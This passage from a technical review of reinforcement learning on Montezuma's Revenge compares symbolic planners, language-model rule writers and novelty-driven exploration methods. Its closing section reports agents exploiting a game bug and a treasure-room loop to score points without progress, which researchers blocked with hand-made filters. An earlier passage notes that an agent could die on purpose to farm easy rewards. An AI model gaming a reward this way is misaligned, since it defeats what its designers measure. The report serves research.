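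| 8 | Lower right ladder | Left of the skull | Either | Yes, then lost | No |
| 9 | Left of the skull | Key | Either | Yes | No |
| 10 | Middle platform | Right door | No | Yes | No |
| 11 | Lower right ladder | Key | Either | No | No |
| 12 | Key | Lower right ladder | Yes | No | No |
| 13 | Lower right ladder | Right door | Yes | No | No |

The planner has no fixed goal such as "open the door". It looks for any plan with a higher quality than the last one, where quality is the sum of a learned number ρ for each subtask in the plan:

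quality(plan) = ρ(s₁, g₁) + ρ(s₂, g₂) + … + ρ(sₙ, gₙ)

Here sᵢ is the symbolic state in which subtask gᵢ starts. One pass of the loop goes like this:

1. The planner searches for a sequence of subtasks that beats the previous plan. An untried subtask has a very high ρ by default, so the planner is keen to include it. Suppose the plan starts with subtask 1.
2. The perception program confirms that the explorer is on the middle platform. The controller, a deep Q-network, plays until the explorer reaches the lower right ladder or time runs out. It receives 1 for arriving and −1 for losing a life. It then goes on to the next subtask in the plan.
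3. The meta-controller checks how often each subtask has succeeded over the last 100 episodes. If the rate is below 90%, the subtask counts as −100. Otherwise, it counts as what it earns in the game, and Lyu and colleagues also use a value of −10 for a mastered subtask to encourage short plans.
4. The meta-controller updates ρ for each subtask and adds up the quality of the plan. The planner then has to beat that figure.

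At first, almost every subtask fails and its ρ falls, so the planner keeps trying others. Once subtasks 1 to 3 work reliably, the plan earns 100 points for the key. If we subtract 10 points for each subtask, this plan is worth 100 − 30 = 70, and the full sequence from 1 to 7 is worth 400 − 70 = 330. Subtask 13 would be a shortcut, but the controller never learns it, so it keeps its −100 and the planner drops it.

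The definition of ρ makes it possible to compare the quality of different plans. Once learning has settled, ρ for a subtask is e + R(s′) − R(s), where e is what the subtask counts for and R is the learned value of a symbolic state. When the planner adds these up along a plan, the R of every intermediate state cancels out because it is added once and subtracted once. R for the starting state is the same for all plans, and R for the final state is zero because nothing remains to be done. The plan with the highest quality therefore has the highest total e. Lyu and colleagues use this to prove that if learning settles, the loop ends with the best plan the expert's rules allow.

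The open-ended goal helped in a test with a taxi on a small grid, where the reward for delivering a passenger fell from one task to the next. A coupon elsewhere on the grid was always worth 10 points. From the eighth task on, the best plan was to fetch the coupon and leave the passenger. SDRL switched to the coupon, while an earlier system with delivery as its fixed goal kept delivering.

In the first room, over 10 runs, SDRL first collected the key after about 0.5 million steps and settled at 400 points after about 1.5 million. The h-DQN baseline still could not reliably score 400 after about 2.5 million steps. Its results also varied more from run to run. Lyu and colleagues thought this was partly because SDRL's subtasks were easier to learn.

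A later comparison suggests that most of this lead comes from the subtasks. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt both systems so that they differed only in how the upper level picks a subtask. SDRL, which uses a planner, then reached 400 points in about 1.5 million steps, a sixth fewer than the roughly 1.8 million needed by h-DQN, which uses an opaque network.

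### How much the expert supplied

An expert had already worked out that the explorer must take the ladders to the key and then go to a door. Lyu and colleagues replied that such knowledge is fairly easy to write down and need not be accurate, because learning corrects the plan. They added that rules carry over between tasks. Taxi and Montezuma's Revenge look very different, but both involve moving between places, being in the same place as an object, and using it. Subtasks 11 to 13 support the point about accuracy, since the rules allowed them and the agent learned that they did not work. But the agent can't discover a subtask for which it has no words. Their experiment covers one room with six named places, whereas a level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms.

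SDRL also assumes that its symbols are already grounded, whereas Garnelo's prototype learned to recognise its three shapes by itself. Lyu and colleagues assume a pre-trained oracle, a program that always answers correctly whether a statement is true of the current screen. They argued that progress in computer vision had made such programs generally available, but for the experiment they wrote special code to find the explorer, the skull, the ladders and the platforms. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) still found a standard object extractor for Atari games unreliable. They had to correct it by hand for each game, which ruled out testing their method on the full suite.

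The score of 400 covers only the opening of the game and is less than a tenth of the human tester's average. Networks without symbols have since scored far more. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether the rules and skills from the first room help in the second.

Finally, the plan shows the order of the subtasks but not how the agent carries them out. Lyu and colleagues claim only "task-level" interpretability, which they call qualitative and demonstrate with charts of which subtasks the agent learned and when, rather than with a study of human readers. The charts show, for instance, that the agent learned subtask 6 early, although it comes late in the final plan, and that the success rate on subtask 8 reached 90% and then fell back to zero. Lyu and colleagues attribute this drop to the instability of deep Q-networks. A reader of the plan can see that the skill disappeared but has to look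 inside an opaque network to find out why.

### Learning the rules instead of writing them

In 2021, three groups of researchers tried to reduce the expert's share of the work. Ma and colleagues kept the named places and the oracle but did without rules about what each action causes. Their system, neural symbolic reinforcement learning (NSRL), learns rules for choosing a subtask. It stores each relation as a table with a row and a column for every object, and enters a 1 where the relation holds. Multiplying two tables finds chains of two relations. If "has" contains a 1 for the explorer and the key, and "opens" contains a 1 for the key and the door, their product contains a 1 for the explorer and the door. The network learns which tables to multiply, in chains of up to four. In the first room, Ma and colleagues extracted two rules, which in plain words are:

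- Go to the key if the explorer does not have it.
- Go to the door if the explorer has the key and the key opens the door.

NSRL reached 400 points after about 1.8 million steps, like h-DQN. The rules are short and sensible, but the researchers had told the system that the key opens the door. They also picked these rules by hand from those with the highest weights, and they acknowledge that the extracted rules are not always true. Another neural network turns the result of the multiplications into Q-values, so the rules do not fully determine the choice of action.

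NSRL provided better evidence for Garnelo's claim about abstraction. In a simulated world of toy blocks, an agent trained to stack four blocks then had to stack more. With four blocks, NSRL averaged 0.940 and an ordinary network 0.937, both close to the best possible score. With seven, NSRL still averaged 0.826 out of a possible 0.880, while the ordinary network dropped to −0.923. The blocks world was already described in symbols, so the experiment didn't test grounding, which means linking symbols to raw input.

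Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, had their agent learn what its actions cause. Inductive logic programming is a way of finding general rules that fit a set of examples. In one test, a robot moves through 16 rooms, some of them behind coloured locks. The agent starts with the most general rule, that the robot reaches any room it tries to enter. When an attempt fails, the program adds a condition to the rule that wrongly predicted success. When an attempt succeeds and no rule predicted it, the program adds a new rule. It ended up with two:

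- The robot reaches room Y from room X if a corridor connects them.
- The robot reaches room Y from room X if there is a lock of colour C between them and the robot has a key of colour C.

The agent can then practise choosing subtasks in a simulation based on these rules, as well as in the real environment. It needed about 40% less experience than an ordinary two-level agent and about 30% less than SDRL. However, Xu and Fekri had removed SDRL's rules about what actions cause, so the comparison shows that learned rules are better than none but doesn't show whether they are as good as an expert's. The agent also got the list of true statements directly from the environment. Xu and Fekri did not test the method on Montezuma's Revenge.

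The fastest of the three in the first room came from Zhuo, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Creativity of AI*. Their system, symbolic options for reinforcement learning (SORL), starts without rules or subtasks. People supplied the five true-or-false statements about the first room that Yao and colleagues later reused, and a function that reads them from the screen. At first the agent acts at random until one of the statements changes. It then writes a rule by comparing the statements before and after:

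conditions = everything true before

added = true after but not before

removed = true before but not after

If the explorer is at the left ladder and the key is there, and a moment later the key is gone and the score is 100 higher, the rule for picking up the key follows directly. A deep Q-network then trains on the new subtask until it succeeds at least 95% of the time, and a planner combines the subtasks into a plan for the highest score.

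This simple comparison also picks up irrelevant conditions. One learned rule, for walking from the middle ladder to the right ladder, requires the key to be present because it was there at the time. The rule is readable, but taken literally, it means the explorer can't make that walk without a key in the room. The system therefore has separate rules for the same walk before and after the explorer takes the key. It avoids learning the walk twice by sharing one skill among all rules with the same effect, so its 11 rules need only seven skills.

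Zhuo and colleagues credit this reuse for the speed of SORL, which reached 400 points after 0.7 million steps. Their versions of SDRL and h-DQN needed more than 1.5 million. The four systems tested in the first room compare as follows, with the original figure for each:

| System | What people supplied | What the system learned | Steps to about 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-DQN | Object detector | Order of goals, movement | 4.3 million |
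| SDRL | Six places, causal rules, symbol reader | Value of each subtask, movement | 1.5 million |
| NSRL | Six places, six relations, symbol reader | Rules for choosing subtasks, movement | 1.8 million |
| SORL | Five statements, symbol reader | Causal rules, subtasks, movement | 0.7 million |

The systems differ in other ways, including their intrinsic rewards, so the last column is only a rough guide. But people chose the places or objects in every case, and that greatly reduces the exploring the agent has to do. The middle, right and left ladders lie along the route to the key, so random play only has to get from one landmark to the next. In the earlier illustration, random play manages each of five manoeuvres once in 20 tries and all five in a row once in 3.2 million. With a landmark after every manoeuvre, and an agent that can reliably return to the last one, the five searches would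 take about 100 tries in total.

The names of the landmarks don't affect how fast SORL learns. If "at the right ladder" were called "statement 17", SORL would learn exactly as fast, but nobody could follow its plan without a list of what the numbers mean. Dividing the route into stages makes rare rewards easier to reach, and giving the stages meaningful names makes the plan readable. A designer who writes down "right ladder, left ladder, key" does both at once, so they look like a single remedy.

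### Language models as authors

Large language models seem well suited to supplying names and rules, since they were trained on text about keys and doors. Yao and colleagues built their system, LLM-SOARL, on top of SORL. People still write the five statements for the first room. The language model first names each skill so that the agent can find it again. In a simpler test, in which an agent delivers coffee and mail in an office, the prompt includes the meanings of the statements and the labels the model may use. When "has coffee" turns false and "delivered coffee" turns true, the model outputs "act(coffee, office)". After the task changed, LLM-SOARL learned faster than SORL.

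In the first room, Yao and colleagues measured whether skills were reused and whether the agent followed an instruction, but didn't compare scores. The language model gave the walk from the right ladder to the middle ladder the same name whether or not the agent had the key, so one skill could cover both cases. SORL had already shared a skill between those two walks in 2021 by matching their effects, so the language model improved the skill's label more than the learning here.

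The language model also turns instructions into rules. The researchers put a blue stone in the room and gave the system the instruction "Do not touch the stone." The language model identified the stone as forbidden, and the program then penalised the agent and ended the episode whenever the agent touched it. The agent broke the rule more and more often during the first 0.7 million steps and had stopped only by 1.5 million. The instruction is easy to read and check, but the network still had to learn to follow it by trial and error.

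Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave the language model a bigger part. It sees a short demonstration, already converted into a list of objects, and writes hundreds of small programs that predict what happens next. One might state that the player dies on touching a skull, another that "left" moves a player on a platform two pixels to the left. The system, PoE-World, combines their predictions by multiplying them:

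p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ × p₂(next)^θ₂ × …

The weights θ reflect how well each program fits what the agent has seen, and the system deletes programs with very low weights. Suppose one program, with weight 2, gives "moves left" a 90% chance and "stays" 10%, and another, with weight 1, gives "moves left" 40% and "stays" 60%. The system raises each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplies the results, which gives 0.9² × 0.4 = 0.324 for "moves left" and 0.1² × 0.6 = 0.006 for "stays". Dividing each product by their sum makes the combined forecast about 98% for "moves left".

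A planner then uses the forecasts to look ahead. The agent needed a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, which never reached a reward, and at most 3,000 steps of its own play to collect the key and score 100 points. It did the same in a rearranged room with more skulls and ladders, without a new demonstration. An agent trained with PPO scored zero in both rooms after 20 million steps. This is strong evidence that explicit rules can save data and transfer to new layouts. But Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that their method does not try to explore efficiently. It relies on a demonstration that shows how the important objects behave. Its programs can total more than 4,000 lines, so each rule is readable, but understanding how they combine takes a good deal of work.

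In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write a single program that imitates the complete game, based on selected moments of play. They also supplied a file describing the objects, the actions and the layout, including the coordinates of the walls. To test the program, they held an action for eight frames in both the program and the real game and checked whether the player ended up on exactly the same pixel. For the actions the agent chose in Montezuma's Revenge, the positions matched 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World's forecasts. For this comparison, they ran PoE-World with a substitute planner because its own was too slow to finish in their set-up.

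With these forecasts, the agent reached five of eight subgoals in order. When it died or got stuck, the test program returned it to the last subgoal it had reached, so it did not have to play the whole route in one attempt. Anyone can look up what the imitation predicts when the explorer walks off a ledge. But another large language model reads the predictions and chooses the next action, and its reasons are no easier to find in its weights than those of a deep Q-network.

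## 2016 to 2026, reaching the reward with networks that stay opaque

While the symbolic systems worked on the first rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, other researchers trained networks that completed the first level and continued beyond it. These networks had no names for objects, no rules and no plans. The researchers changed the experience the agent learned from, but the weights remained as hard to read as in 2015.

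Random play reaches the first key about once every half a million steps, or nine hours of play, by OpenAI's estimate. The deep Q-network of 2015 acted mostly at random only for about its first half million steps, so on average it would have reached the key this way only once or twice. Researchers got around this by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar places or by letting it start closer to a reward.

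### Counting screens that never repeat

An agent with a table can count its visits to each state and give itself a bonus that shrinks with the count N, usually in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus after 100 visits is then a tenth of the bonus after one. Exact counts are useless on Atari because almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some pixel and so has a count of zero.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* replaced the count with a pseudo-count. It uses a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability the model would assign to the same screen straight afterwards. If these were ordinary frequencies, one more sighting would add 1 to both the count N̂ and the total n̂:

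ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 0.10 × 0.89 / 0.01 = 8.9. If the probability jumps from 0.0001 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 0.01, so the screen is practically new. Similar screens raise each other's probabilities, which means that a screen can have a high pseudo-count even if the agent has never met exactly that picture. The agent then receives this bonus on top of the game's reward:

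bonus = 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01)

A completely new screen earns 0.5, and one with a pseudo-count of 8.9 earns 0.017. For comparison, collecting the key earned the 2015 network a reward of 1.

The researchers tested the pseudo-counts on Freeway, using an agent that alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and moving up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, grew with later crossings, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. It was only a fraction of the true number of visits, but for a bonus, ranking states correctly by how often they were visited matters more than matching the true counts.

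They then added the bonus to Double DQN, the version of the deep Q-network that overestimates values less. Within 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent consistently moved through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. Without the bonus, it missed most of the rooms. One of five runs reached a steady 6,600 points, more than the human tester's 4,367. It did so by 100 million frames, half as many as the 2015 network trained on.

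The 2015 network may have scored zero because it planned badly or because it had never received a reward to plan for. This comparison favours the second explanation, since the same kind of Q-network crossed 15 rooms once it received a bonus for reaching new ones. But the researchers also changed the 2015 method by mixing the usual target with the return the agent actually went on to collect, which carries a late reward back to early actions much faster than bootstrapping alone. This change improved results with and without the bonus.

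### Rewarding a network's prediction errors

Density models were awkward to run with many copies of a game at once. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty with two neural networks instead. One has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). The other, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent meets and tries to produce the same list. The bonus is the predictor's error:

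bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose the fixed network outputs (0.3, −0.8) for a new room and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.2). The bonus is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. After the agent has seen many similar screens, the predictor might output (0.28, −0.79), and the bonus drops to 0.0005. The fixed network's numbers have no meaning except as targets, which the predictor can learn to match for familiar screens but hasn't yet learned to match for new ones.

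In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the fixed network on every possible screen, which would remove the bonus. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on pictures of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of pictures of another digit. Its error on new pictures of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose, so the error tracked how unfamiliar the digit was.

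They also treated the end of a game differently for the two kinds of reward. Imagine a player trying a risky jump towards a secret room. If death cuts off all future novelty, the player will be too cautious, although dying really costs only the time needed to get back. The agent therefore adds up novelty across games. It adds up the score only within a game, because otherwise it could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and start again. The network estimates the two returns separately and adds them:

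V = V(score) + V(novelty)

This also allows a different discount factor for each. Looking further ahead helped with the score and hurt with novelty.

Burda and colleagues trained most of their agents with PPO for 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. Mhammedi and Cohan report its score as 8,152 with sticky actions. In another experiment, agents trained on only the novelty bonus, without the game's score, still found more than half the rooms. One run found 21, and four of five runs in the best setting reached a return of 6,700 at some point. Collecting keys and opening doors earns points and also leads to new screens, so an agent looking for novelty scores points along the way. Once these interactions became routine, the bonus no longer encouraged them, and the agents' scores fell.

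Over one game, the bonus rises when the explorer narrowly escapes an enemy, passes an obstacle or picks up an object, and it is highest when he first reaches a torch. It also rises when he loses a life, so a person reading a chart of the bonus has to look at the screen to tell which of these has happened.

### Agents drawn to noise

Novelty bonuses can fail when something in the environment is unpredictable. In the standard thought experiment, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen finds a television showing static. It can never predict the static, so it keeps earning reward and stays there. Random network distillation partly avoids this because its predictor only has to match a fixed, deterministic function of the current screen. But each screen of static is new, and Mhammedi and Cohan note that the bonus can stay high for such screens.

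Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the agent for improvement in its predictions instead. Their method, learning-progress monitoring, trains one network to predict the next screen and another to estimate how large that network's error would have been before its latest update:

bonus = expected log error before the update − log error now

If the error on some event falls from 0.08 to 0.04, the bonus is ln(0.08) − ln(0.04) = 0.69. If the error on static stays at 0.5, the bonus is 0. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the expected bonus is zero only when the model has learned nothing.

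The maze test used three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. One version was clean, one had a wall showing static, and in one the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Learning-progress monitoring covered the most places in both noisy versions, 1,434 and 1,340. A method that rewards distance from remembered screens did slightly better in the clean maze. The pattern was similar on a task with a car in a valley, where noise reduced the coverage of learning-progress monitoring from 76.5% to 67.0% and that of random network distillation from 45.5% to 28.0%. Three other methods covered about 90% without noise, so the noise resistance of learning-progress monitoring came with lower coverage when there was no noise.

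On Montezuma's Revenge, the new agent first scored within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 40 to 50 million. This improves on random network distillation, but not on every earlier method. If a step covers the usual four frames, the new agent first scored within 80 million frames, while the pseudo-count agent of 2016 was already crossing 15 rooms after 50 million frames. The noise in these experiments was also artificial, because Atari games don't normally show random static, and sticky actions disturb the agent's moves without adding any.

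### Whether novelty bonuses help in other games

In 2019, Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues argued that progress on Montezuma's Revenge had given a misleading picture of exploration research. They added several published exploration bonuses to the same Rainbow agent. These raised its score on Montezuma's Revenge but did not meaningfully outperform epsilon-greedy exploration on other hard games, and they often did worse on easy games. The researchers suspected that changes in network design explained part of the gains others had credited to better exploration.

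Exploration bonuses help on more than one game, but an agent that already gets frequent rewards gains little from them and may waste time exploring. Adding the pseudo-count bonus to A3C raised the median score across 60 games only slightly. The agent did clearly better on at least a quarter of the games, though, and the number on which it failed to beat random play by 50% fell from 15 to 10. Random network distillation set records on Gravitar and Venture but scored −3 on Pitfall, another game with very rare rewards. The mixed targets of 2016 helped even without a bonus.

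DeepMind's agents showed the same trade-off. The agent Never Give Up was the first to score on Pitfall without knowledge specific to the game, but on average it did worse than R2D2, an earlier agent that was based on the deep Q-network and had a short-term memory. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech and colleagues tried to combine Never Give Up's ability to score on games like Pitfall with R2D2's stronger average performance.

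Agent57 inherits two measures of novelty from Never Give Up and multiplies them:

novelty reward = novelty within this game × novelty over all training

The part for the current game compares the present screen with a memory of earlier screens from that game. It compares only features that the agent's actions can influence, because comparing raw images would reward an agent for standing still in a busy street. The part for all of training comes from random network distillation and is kept within fixed limits, so it can lower the reward as the game becomes familiar without removing it.

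Many copies of the agent play at once, some mainly for points and others mainly for novelty. Each copy has a meta-controller that chooses how much weight to give novelty and how far ahead to look. It favours settings that have recently brought high scores and occasionally tries neglected ones. In Skiing, for instance, it can choose to look further ahead.

In 2020, Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge. Its fifth-percentile score, which reflects its hardest games, was 117% of the human level. MuZero, a DeepMind agent with higher mean and median scores, had a fifth-percentile score of 0.03%. According to *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026), Agent57 and Never Give Up trained on tens of billions of frames. MEME, Agent57's successor, scored 9,429 on Montezuma's Revenge, not far above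 random network distillation.

### Turning a moment of novelty into a skill

A novelty bonus fades once a place becomes familiar, so the agent may forget how to get there. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) creates lasting subtasks from sharp rises in novelty. The agent identifies which parts of the screen caused the rise and makes reproducing them a goal.

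A ready-made vision model first cuts the screen into pieces. The agent then estimates each piece's Shapley value, which is the average rise in novelty from adding that piece, taken over every order in which the pieces could be added. Suppose novelty is 0.2 with only the explorer's new position, 0.1 with only a sword, and 0.7 with both. The position adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The sword's is 0.3. Pieces with unusually high values define the subtask, and the agent ignores the rest of the screen when it checks whether it has succeeded.

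As a result, one skill works in many situations. If a subtask requires only that the explorer be in a certain part of the screen, the agent can complete it in different rooms, with different scores and enemies. Over five runs on Montezuma's Revenge, the agent did better than both an agent that used novelty without subtasks and one whose subtasks required the whole screen to match.

This agent picks its own landmarks, whereas people chose the ladders and keys in the symbolic systems. The landmarks are also partly readable. A box around the pixels that define a subtask is more reliable than a saliency map drawn afterwards, because the program tests only those pixels. But the boxes have no names, and some mark odd subtasks, such as picking up a key with exactly one life left. Others follow moving enemies that the agent can't control. The policies that carry out the subtasks are still opaque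 networks.

### Learning a game from its end

Another way to make rewards less rare is to start the agent near one. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, OpenAI used one recording of a successful game and trained an agent on it backwards:

1. The program restores the game to a moment near the end of the recording, and the agent plays on from there.
2. PPO trains the network on the points it scores. The agent gets no reward for copying the person's moves.
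3. When at least 20% of the attempts score as much as the person did from that moment, the program moves the starting point slightly earlier.
4. This continues until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

In the first room, the agent starts right in front of the key and only has to jump to reach it. It then starts halfway up the ladder, then before the skull, then on the rope. At each stage it has one new piece to learn and has already learned the steps that follow.

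OpenAI measured the saving on Blind Cliffwalk, the row of N states in which one wrong action ends the game. Random play needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward, but an agent that learns backwards needs on the order of N steps for each state, or N² in total. For 20 states, that is about 400 steps instead of a million. A method from 2016 had also started games from moments in human play, but it lacked the gradual movement from the end to the beginning that OpenAI found vital.

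The recording for Montezuma's Revenge lasts about 15 minutes and reaches 71,500 points. Novices made it with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The agent trained for two weeks on 128 graphics processors, playing about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play, and then scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than the novices had and used a key that they didn't know reappears after a while.

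Its average score fell to 10,000 with sticky actions and to 8,400 with a 1% chance of a random action. The agent coped well with a delayed start of up to 30 idle steps, so it was not just replaying button presses, but it played well only in situations close to those in the recorded game. OpenAI had the resources for only one full training run, so the result is also weak evidence of how reliably the method works. The method did much worse on Gravitar and Pitfall.

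### Going back before exploring

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, then at Uber, removed the need for a human recording with Go-Explore, published in 2019 and revised in 2021. The method keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and the best route to each. The program picks a place, restores the saved game there, explores with random actions for a while, and adds any new places to the archive. Backward learning then trains a network on the best routes.

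The archive addresses a weakness of novelty bonuses called detachment. Suppose an agent explores the start of two corridors and then follows one to its end. The start of the other corridor is now familiar and brings little bonus, so the agent has no reason to go back, although the rest of that corridor is still unexplored. The archive stores the place where the agent stopped in that corridor so that it can return there and continue exploring.

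Places have to be coarser than exact screens, or the archive would fill up with near-duplicates. Go-Explore groups screens into cells. In the version without knowledge of the game, screens that look the same after heavy shrinking share a cell. In the other version, people define cells by facts such as the explorer's room, position and number of keys. Leaving out small constants, Carlson gives the score of a cell as:

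score = M × [ 1 + Σ w / vᵖ + Σ w′ ]

Each v is one of three counts: how often the program has seen the cell, how often it has started from it, and how often it has started from it since last finding something new there. The weights w′ apply to neighbouring cells missing from the archive, and M favours later levels. The chance of picking a cell is proportional to its score. If w = 1 and p = ½, a cell the program has started from 4 times gets 0.5 from that count, and one it has started from 100 times gets 0.1.

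Go-Explore's final networks averaged 43,791 points with sticky actions when the method had no knowledge of the game, while the 2019 version averaged more than 650,000 with the hand-made cells. Much of Go-Explore's performance therefore depends on a person deciding which differences between screens matter. The search also ran on a game without randomness, where a saved route always leads to the same place. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues tested a version in which a trained network returns to the chosen cell without needing saved games.

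Carlson tested whether the shape of the explored area could guide the choice of cells. Carlson's method, TopoExplore, adds one term to Go-Explore that favours cells around any unvisited region the archive completely surrounds. It finds these holes with homology, a mathematical method for counting loops that cannot be filled in. TopoExplore found the goal in 167 of 189 artificial worlds with hidden chambers and mazes, while Go-Explore found it in 152.

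On Montezuma's Revenge, the extra geometric term made no clear difference. After 60 million frames of exploration with hand-made cells, the median best route scored 27,500 with the term and 30,000 without it over 50 paired runs, a difference that chance could easily explain. The archive had surrounded an unvisited room in only 7 of 100 runs. A variant that also looked for features such as doors and keys reached a median of 36,000, against 31,400 for Go-Explore over 200 pairs, and Carlson attributes most of that gain to the variant's preference for doors and keys.

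### GowU, a search that copies its winners

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) goes further in separating the search for rewards from the training of a network. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that an agent with a novelty bonus does unnecessary work by repeatedly retraining its policy to reach places whose bonus is already shrinking. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), trains no policy while it explores.

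GowU runs 128 copies of the game, called particles, in four groups of 32. Each particle is a saved state of the emulator with a score. A round of the search on Montezuma's Revenge goes as follows:

1. Each living particle picks a random action and mostly holds it for 5 to 15 steps, with a 20% chance at each step of a different random action. It stops early if it scores, so that it doesn't die before the program can save the gain.
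2. A particle that loses a life is dead. The program saves the new state of every survivor and records which state it came from.
3. The program picks the group's winner, the living particle with the most points. If several are level, the one with the highest uncertainty wins. Uncertainty here is the error of random network distillation.
4. Every dead particle becomes a copy of the winner. The other survivors continue from where they are.
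5. If the whole group has died, each particle goes back one to three saved states and tries again.

If three living particles have 400, 400 and 100 points and uncertainties of 0.2, 0.9 and 2.0, the second is chosen because it has the higher uncertainty of the two tied for the most points. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, so most choices depend on uncertainty.

After 10 to 20 rounds, all 32 particles in the group become copies of its winner. If a group's best score is below the best score across all four groups, it moves to the leading particle's state. Groups with equal scores continue separately, but they share one measure of uncertainty, so when one group explores a place, the others become less likely to go there.

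Copying helps because a single success is enough to carry the whole group forward. Mhammedi and Cohan show this with a tree in which the right path forks at every level, one branch leading on and the other into a trap. Inside a trap, four of every six branches end immediately. One random walker gets past 20 forks about once in a million tries. Now let a large population walk, and replace those that hit a dead end with copies of survivors. If x is the share on the right path, the share at the next level is:

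3x / (2(1 + 2x))

This lowers the share from 100% to 50%, 37.5% and 32%, and it levels off at 25%. Half of the walkers on the right path take the wrong fork each time, but the traps keep killing walkers, and the copies that replace them offset the loss from the right path. The number of steps then grows only slightly faster than the depth of the tree. The argument depends on wrong turns being deadly. Mhammedi and Cohan point out that, for any search method, it is possible to construct a tree that takes exponentially long to search.

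In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer who stands on a safe platform never dies, so survival alone doesn't select for progress. This fits the ablations, which switched off parts of the method. When the winner was a random survivor instead of the most uncertain one, the search failed to finish the first level. Without the regular merging of each group, it did only slightly better. Two or four groups worked about equally well, eight did worse because each then had only 16 particles, and a single group did worst. Redrawing settings such as the number of steps in each round was more reliable than fixing them for a whole run.

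### From the winners' routes to a network

The search produces a route, or chain of saved states, but not a policy. Sticky actions make it impossible to follow the route by repeating its button presses, so GowU discards the actions and trains a network by backward learning. Each training run uses ten routes from different searches and cuts each into up to ten segments that end at rewards, so the network can learn several parts of the game at once. The starting point moves back when at least 20% of recent attempts succeed, as in OpenAI's version, but it also moves forward when too few do. At the beginning of the game, the network has to succeed 95% of the time.

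Across 100 searches of 400 million frames each, GowU's best routes on Montezuma's Revenge averaged 98,249 points. Its trained networks averaged 196,312 with sticky actions, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore without knowledge of the game and 8,152 for random network distillation. The worst of ten training runs averaged 130,501. On Pitfall, GowU's networks scored 101,972 and Go-Explore's scored 6,945. GowU also trained a simulated robot hand to open a door from camera images with a 98% success rate, although the search got an extra reward for touching the handle.

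These figures come from different set-ups, since Mhammedi and Cohan took the rival methods' scores from the original papers. Their claim to explore ten times as efficiently applies only to the search. Ten searches of 400 million frames add up to 4 billion, and backward learning then took another 15 to 20 billion. Random network distillation used 2 billion frames in total. In GowU, finding the rewards now takes fewer frames than learning to collect them reliably.

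The methods also differ in what they need besides the screen and the score:

| Method | Extra help | Frames | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | None | 100 million | 6,600 in one run |
| Random network distillation | None | 2 billion | 8,152 |
| Backward learning | Human recording, saved states | 50 billion | 74,500 (10,000 with sticky actions) |
| Go-Explore | Saved states, shrunken screens as cells, no randomness during the search | Billions | 43,791 |
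| Agent57 | None | Tens of billions | Above the human baseline |
| GowU | Saved states, a signal for lost lives, a filter for one bug | About 20 billion | 196,312 |

Saved states make the largest difference. They let a program retry the skull repeatedly without climbing down to it each time, which neither a human player nor a real robot can do. Mhammedi and Cohan reply that much training already happens in simulators and that the finished network plays without resets.

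None of this help makes the resulting network easier to read. Anyone can inspect the route behind a GowU network by loading its saved states. But the network that learned from the route takes in four grey pictures and the picture on which it last scored, and outputs a probability for each joystick move. Rare rewards and opacity can therefore be separate problems in practice, since these researchers largely overcame the first without addressing the second.

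### Points for nothing

During the search, Mhammedi and Cohan discovered an undocumented bug in the game. Each level has a middle room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the explorer jumps left from the rope in that room while carrying a key and hits the skull's platform, the game takes the key and awards points, as if he had opened a door. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so he can fetch it and repeat this forever without getting any further.

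GowU is especially vulnerable to such a loop because it always favors the particle with the most points. Once one particle finds the trick, the program copies that particle, and the whole population can get stuck in the same level. Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a filter by hand to prevent this. Whenever a particle scores, the filter compares part of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room and checks for sudden movement near the rope. If it detects both, it marks the particle as dead. The filter relies on knowledge of this particular game, even though the comparison with Go-Explore is for methods without such knowledge.

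A second loop, already well known, lets an agent stay in a treasure room and collect 1,000 points repeatedly. In the final tests, the program throws out any game with 30 or more such rewards in a row. Without these two filters, an agent could have scored higher while making less progress through the pyramid.

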